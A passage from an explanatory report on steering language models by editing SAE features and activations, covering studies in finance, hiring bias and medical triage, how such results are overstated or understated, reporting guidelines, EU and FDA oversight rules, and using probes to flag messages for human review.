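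In the short version, the risk raised the probability that Qwen3.5-9B-Base would recommend selling by 3.2 percentage points. In the longest version, the effect was 0.4 points, no larger than the effect of irrelevant paragraphs, but the model could still state the risk for all 12 companies when asked directly.

Liu and Liu tracked SAE features for default, litigation and loan conditions. In the risk paragraph, these features were about 60 times as active as on neutral text in short documents, and 30 times as active in long ones. At the last token before the decision, their activity didn't distinguish documents with the risk from documents without it, even in short documents, where the risk did affect the decision.

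As with the medical features in multiple-choice triage, it is therefore better to edit these features at the paragraph's tokens than at the last token. Boosting them at the last token would probably make the model warier of every company, whatever its report contained. In this model, an edit at the paragraph's tokens could affect the decision through attention to the paragraph or through a running summary of the text that some layers keep. Both routes weaken in long documents, so an edit that works on a two-page extract may fail on a full annual report. A trial should use documents as long as those the system will normally read.

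These results don't rule out edits at the last token in general, because Liu and Liu tracked only a small set of features. But they also found no single direction that carried the judgement. A simpler remedy was to have the model answer a question about the risk first and then decide with that answer in its context, which raised the effect in the longest documents to 8.5 points.

The study also shows why a dose check needs to measure both order and size. Liu and Liu wrote seven versions of each risk, from nearly harmless to near default. The model put 93% of pairs in the right order in short documents and 79% in long ones. But the difference between the mildest and most severe versions shrank by a factor of 5.6 in the long documents, so the model could still rank the risks while giving them almost no weight.

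### What banks might do with steering

In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2025), two quantitative analysts at Barclays, propose that banks use SAE features to monitor credit-scoring models and flag biased language in loan applications. They also suggest steering as a cheaper alternative to fine-tuning, for example to adapt fraud detection or stress-test portfolios. They present these as potential uses, and their views do not represent the bank's.

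Their steering tests are much narrower. In one, they gave a model a single sentence about a company whose revenue had fallen but which had secured long-term financing. Boosting a feature for credit ratings and financial recovery raised the model's sentiment score from 3 to 4.

In the other, a small Gemma model sorted sentences about companies into five classes, from very negative to very positive. Human annotators had labelled each sentence by what it meant for the company's financial health. Steering with a credit-risk feature raised the number of "very positive" sentences the model classified correctly from 654 to 953, and accuracy also improved in the other classes. Because each sentence has a right answer, this tests accuracy rather than preference. Tatsat and Shater report no random control. They suggest that steering might replace instructions such as "Analyze from a credit risk perspective",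 but they don't compare the two.

Finance professionals don't appear to have rated steered output in any of these four studies. The closest evidence is a comparison with professional forecasts. Gemma had wrongly predicted that Treasury bill rates would rise during the 2008 crisis, so Chen and colleagues boosted a feature for quantitative easing, in which a central bank buys bonds to support the economy. The model then predicted a fall, much as professional forecasters had at the time. But the forecasters never saw the model's answers, and the researchers chose the feature after finding the error.

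Wu counted large crypto holdings by low-risk investors as a warning sign, but noted that such rules are not formal judgements of suitability. A financial adviser could judge suitability by reading an investor's profile alongside the steered and unsteered portfolios, without knowing which was which.

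## Stating how much control was achieved

Someone who reads "steering made the model safer" in an abstract can't tell whether the researchers counted decisions, compared averages or only trained a probe. The table gives the strongest claim each kind of evidence supports if the result was favourable, using an emergency feature in a triage model as the example.

| Evidence | Strongest sentence it supports |
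|---|---|
| The feature's values on new messages, with and without emergencies | "The feature is active on such cases and mostly inactive on others." |
| A probe's score on new messages | "The activations contain information that separates emergencies from other messages." |
| More changed answers than between two unsteered runs | "The edit changes the model's answers." |
| A larger effect than nearly all random edits and unrelated features | "The effect depends on which feature we edit." |
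| Decision flips in each direction, on emergencies and on harmless messages | "The edit makes the model mark more messages urgent." |
| Corrections, disruptions and false alarms on new cases, scored against experts' answers | "Steering improved decisions on this test set." |
| The same counts for a well-tuned prompt | "Steering improved decisions more than the best prompt we found." |
| Experts' blind ratings of steered and unsteered answers | "Experts judged the steered answers acceptable more often." |
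| The same edit, without further tuning, on cases from other clinics | "The improvement also appeared at the two other clinics we tested." |
| A randomised comparison among the staff who use the model | "Steering improved decisions in use at this clinic." |

Each sentence should also name the model, the task and the steering strength.

The best result in the triage trial supports the statement "Adding the direction made Qwen use urgent phrases in more of its answers to hazardous messages." It does not show that Qwen's decisions improved, because Basu and colleagues scored the answers by searching for phrases and did not report false alarms for that run.

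### Common overstatements

A paper that reports only the best strength hides how many others failed. It should give the results for every strength and state which one the researchers chose before the test. Emphasising a weak strength can also mislead, by making control look less effective than it was. Basu and colleagues call a strength of 1 "standard" and stress that it brought no net gain. But they scaled their direction to length 1 and don't report the length of Qwen's activations, so a strength of 1 may have changed those activations very little.

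The share of missed hazards that an edit corrects means little without the share of originally caught hazards that it loses. In the triage trial, the Steerling edit corrected 22% of missed hazards and the Qwen edit corrected 24%, but the Steerling edit lost 51% of the hazards the model had originally caught, compared with 6% for the Qwen edit. A paper should always report both rates, along with the false alarms.

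Probe accuracy does not measure control, and it may not even measure what information the model has. Basu and colleagues write that Qwen "knows that it knows" about hazards, citing their steering direction's AUC of 0.81 in separating caught from missed hazards. They computed the direction from those same 144 hazards and describe no separate test cases for this figure. With 3,584 numbers per activation, a difference of averages would separate even two randomly chosen groups better than chance if it were tested on the cases used to compute it. It would be safer to write "the direction separated the cases we made it from" and then report the result on new cases.

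An average can also make an effect look more reliable than it is. Before editing the models, Karvonen and Marks found racial gaps of up to 12 points when they averaged over four anti-bias instructions, but up to 15 points for particular combinations of model, company and instruction. A paper should report the worst combination as well as the average. For decisions about individual cases, it should report the share of decisions that moved in the intended direction.

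"Expert-validated" suggests that experts judged the steered answers. In the triage trial, physicians labelled the cases and software scored the answers, so "scored against physicians' labels" would be accurate. Liu and colleagues use "expert validation" for a physician's check of 100 hallucination labels, which did not assess whether the steered model's decisions were clinically sound.

In the main decision trials, researchers edited open models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Karvonen and Marks also found bias in three commercial models but did not edit them. Their abstract lists the commercial and open models together before it describes the edit, so a hurried reader could conclude that the edit worked on all of them. Results vary with size even within one family of models. The same edit lowered Gemma 3 12B's MMLU score by over three times as many points as Gemma 3 27B's. A paper should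 therefore describe the edit as untested in far larger models.

### When failure is overstated

The triage paper's title states that mechanistic methods "cannot correct language model errors", but the trial covered one task, two models and four implementations. At high strengths, edits at layers 22 and 23 of Qwen corrected more hazards than they disrupted, by 11 and 15 cases respectively. The title conflicts with these counts, and the paper's conclusion mentions only the gain at layer 23.

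The phrase list could have counted mere changes of wording as corrections, which would support the title, but it could also have missed real corrections. If the scoring is too crude to establish success, it is a poor basis for claiming that success is impossible.

The failure of one implementation is also weak evidence against a whole method. The SAE edit may never have taken effect, and the Steerling results look much like ordinary variation between runs. The remaining evidence comes from adding one kind of direction at two neighbouring layers of one model. Basu and colleagues did not try the affine edit, an edit at several layers at once, or the direction that separates hazards from harmless cases. They suggest that the gap between the probe and the model's answers may be a fundamental property of language models, but their test was too narrow to rule out a poor choice of edit as the cause.

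A null result is most useful when the paper states how large an effect it rules out. With $b$ corrections and $c$ disruptions among $n$ hazards, an approximate 95% confidence interval for the change in sensitivity is

$$\frac{b-c}{n} \pm 1.96\,\frac{\sqrt{b+c-(b-c)^2/n}}{n}$$

At layer 22, steering at strength 1 produced 6 corrections and 6 disruptions among 144 hazards, a net change of 0 ± 4.7 points. "No effect" should therefore read "a change of less than about 5 points in either direction". Strength 10 produced 19 corrections and 4 disruptions, a net change of 10.4 ± 6.3 points, or roughly 4 to 17. Both intervals cover only random variation in the flips and don't account for the crude scoring or the change in decoding.

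The claims in the body of the paper are more cautious than its title. Basu and colleagues list testing only one task and two models as limitations, and they conclude that current methods "do not reliably translate into effective error correction", which is a reasonable summary of their four attempts.

### Three published claims, rewritten

The favourable claim comes from Karvonen and Marks, who describe their edit as "consistently reducing bias to very low levels (typically under 1%, always below 2.5%)". Their data support this version:

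> In four open models with 12 to 27 billion parameters, an affine edit at every layer kept the average racial and gender gaps in interview rates below 2.5 percentage points in every setting we tested. The prompts also contained anti-bias instructions, and a gender gap of 5.4 points remained under one of them. MMLU accuracy fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points. We did not test random edits or measure whether the models chose better applicants.

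The rewrite should also mention interview rates. Karvonen and Marks report that the edit changed average acceptance rates by at most 1.8%, but that figure comes from the simple settings, where the models showed little bias to begin with. When the prompt included Meta's company details, the edit raised the rate in Gemma 3 12B by more than 13 points.

Liu and colleagues make the mixed claim. They conclude that steering reasoning features "significantly improved accuracy" on two medical benchmarks, with a "consistent positive trend" on a third. A more accurate version would be:

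When we steered one open model with 8 billion parameters at strength 2, its accuracy was 2.9 points higher on MedQA and 3.1 points higher on PubMedQA. At strength 4, it was 2.1 and 2.9 points higher. The differences of 1.7 and 2.0 points on MedMCQA could be due to chance. We did not compare steering the chosen features with steering random ones or with longer reasoning, so we don't know whether the features' meaning matters.

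If the researchers chose the features by their accuracy on the test questions, the paper should also warn that the gains may be smaller on new questions.

The negative claim is the title of the triage paper. A title such as "Four attempts to correct missed hazards by steering two language models" would fit the trial, and the abstract could then report:

Adding a direction at layer 23 of Qwen 2.5 7B, at the highest of five strengths, raised the number of hazards detected by our phrase list from 65 to 80 out of 144. We did not count false alarms or test a random direction at that strength. Clamping SAE features changed no decisions, but we did not confirm that the edit took effect. Editing concepts in Steerling-8B did no better than editing random concepts.

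The rewritten claims are longer than the originals, but a reader can use them to decide whether to try the method. The original triage title might lead a hospital to dismiss steering, and the original hiring claim might lead an employer to skip its own test.

### The minimum report

A steering paper should give readers enough detail to repeat the edit and recalculate the main result:

- **Model:** the exact version, number format, prompt and decoding settings, for both steered and unsteered runs.
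- **Feature:** how the researchers found it, which alternatives they tried, and which cases they used to choose it.
- **Edit:** the formula, layer and tokens, and every strength tried, also expressed as a share of the activation's usual size.
- **Decisions:** a full table for every strength, with harmless cases included.
- **Controls:** repeated unsteered runs, random edits, unrelated features, a good prompt and a check that the edit took effect.
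- **Side effects:** the tests used, the size of loss they could detect, and results for different groups of people.
- **Experts:** their qualifications, what they judged, what they knew about the edit, and how often they disagreed.
- **Materials:** the code, the cases where privacy allows, and all model outputs.

The decision table needs only eight numbers per strength. This is how it looks for the best edit in the triage trial:

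| Case and unsteered decision | Flagged with steering | Not flagged with steering |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard, flagged | 61 | 4 |
| Hazard, not flagged | 19 | 60 |
| Harmless, flagged | not reported | not reported |
| Harmless, not flagged | not reported | not reported |

With all eight numbers, a reader could calculate sensitivity, specificity and both kinds of flip, with a confidence interval for each. Basu and colleagues have put their code, model outputs and physician-written vignettes online, so others may be able to work out some of the missing numbers and rescore the answers.

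### Reporting guidelines

Basu and colleagues followed the 27-item checklist in *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024). The checklist is for studies of clinical prediction models, which estimate whether a patient has or will develop a condition, but many of its items also suit a steering trial. Researchers should report who assessed the outcomes and whether the assessors were blinded, justify the sample size, and explain how the test data differ from the development data. They should also give confidence intervals, including for important subgroups, and state whether their protocol, data and code are available.

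TRIPOD+AI has no item on editing activations. The closest items concern model updating, such as recalibrating a risk score for a new hospital. Under these items, researchers should report the updated model's performance, but they need not count the decisions that became right or wrong, test a random edit, or check that the change took effect.

The checklist in the triage paper shows how much can be missed because of this gap. Basu and colleagues marked "model development" as not applicable because the language models were already trained, although they had trained an SAE and made steering directions themselves. For sample size, they refer readers to a passage that gives the number of cases but no reason for it. Collins and colleagues warn that the checklist is not a tool for judging a study's quality.

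A newer extension, *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025), adds items on the model's version, the prompts, settings such as temperature, and agreement between assessors. Researchers could list the steering strength among the settings, but no item specifically covers the layer, the feature, the strength or random controls. Researchers running a medical steering trial can therefore follow TRIPOD-LLM for the model and the cases, and add the details of the edit, the controls and the decision table. For trials with patients or staff, Collins and colleagues list separate guidelines, DECIDE-AI for early clinical evaluation and CONSORT-AI for clinical trials.

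### What the law requires on human oversight

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, notice and address malfunctions, override its output and stop it. These duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the timetable in July. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, the rules will apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027 and to those embedded in products from 2 August 2028. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists employment and credit assessment among the stand-alone uses.

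Basu and colleagues argue that such rules assume interpretability lets people correct errors. But a recruiter can override a recommendation by inviting the applicant anyway, without knowing anything about the model's features. Evidence about steering becomes relevant if a company offers a steering control as the way for staff to correct the system. The company should then show that staff who use the control fix more decisions than they make wrong. If the company builds a fixed edit into its product, it should test the edited model for accuracy and bias.

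The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. Its final guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), explains which software for clinicians falls outside the legal definition of a device. One condition is that clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software. Faruq and Deoras (2026) explain in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* that the FDA recommends a plain-language account of how the developers built and validated the software, including the results of clinical validation studies.

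A list of active features probably wouldn't meet this condition by itself. To check an urgent label on the lithium message, a doctor needs to see the lithium, the ibuprofen and the symptoms, and knowing that an "emergency" feature was highly active would not help much. Steering evidence is more relevant to the account of validation. If clinicians use the steered model, the account should describe results for that model, and if they can adjust the steering strength, the results should cover the whole permitted range.

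Basu and colleagues also cite the FDA's 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices as a source of oversight requirements, but a draft imposes none, and the FDA has placed the final version on the lower-priority B-list of its guidance agenda. Their advice that regulators seek evidence that an interpretability tool helps people detect and correct errors is still sound, and such evidence would be worth having even if steering worked well.

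### Flagging cases for human review

Basu and colleagues also suggest leaving the model's answers alone and using a probe to flag messages for a nurse.

For this purpose, it doesn't matter whether the model uses the information that the probe detects. A probe that mainly responds to words like "overdose" would still be useful if it found hazards in the clinic's messages. But it must not depend on differences between physicians' vignettes and patients' messages, because a clinic receives only patients' messages. Even if a probe caught all 12 hazards in the triage trial's real messages, the 95% Wilson interval for its sensitivity would extend down to 76%.

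The probe also has to catch the hazards that the model misses. Suppose 1,000 messages contain 60 hazards, and the model catches 40 of them. A probe catches 54 of the 60, a sensitivity of 90%, but these include the 40 that the model already caught, so it finds 14 of the 20 missed hazards, or 70%. If it also flags 45 (5%) of the 900 harmless messages that the model marked "routine", the nurse has to read 59 extra messages to find 14 hazards. That may be a good use of the nurse's time, but the probe's sensitivity isn't enough to judge this.

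A trial should compare the probe with simpler methods of flagging hazards. A classifier trained on word counts and a second prompt requesting the model's estimate of how likely an emergency is both work without access to the model's activations. If either finds as many of the missed hazards with the same number of flags, the clinic has little reason to use the probe. The clinic would also have to retest the probe, and probably retrain it, whenever it changed the model.

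The nurse's decisions need testing too. Faruq and Deoras describe automation bias, or relying too much on a system's suggestions, which can lead people to overlook a problem because no alert appeared. A trial could randomly assign messages to nurses with or without the flags, then measure how many hazards they act on and how long they take. It should report unflagged hazards separately, since nurses may read those messages less carefully once they trust the flags.

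An alarm sold instead of a steered model may still be subject to medical device regulation. Faruq and Deoras classify software as a device if it analyses a patient's information to detect a life-threatening condition, such as stroke or sepsis, and alerts a clinician. A probe that raises an alarm about lithium poisoning would probably be a device too.
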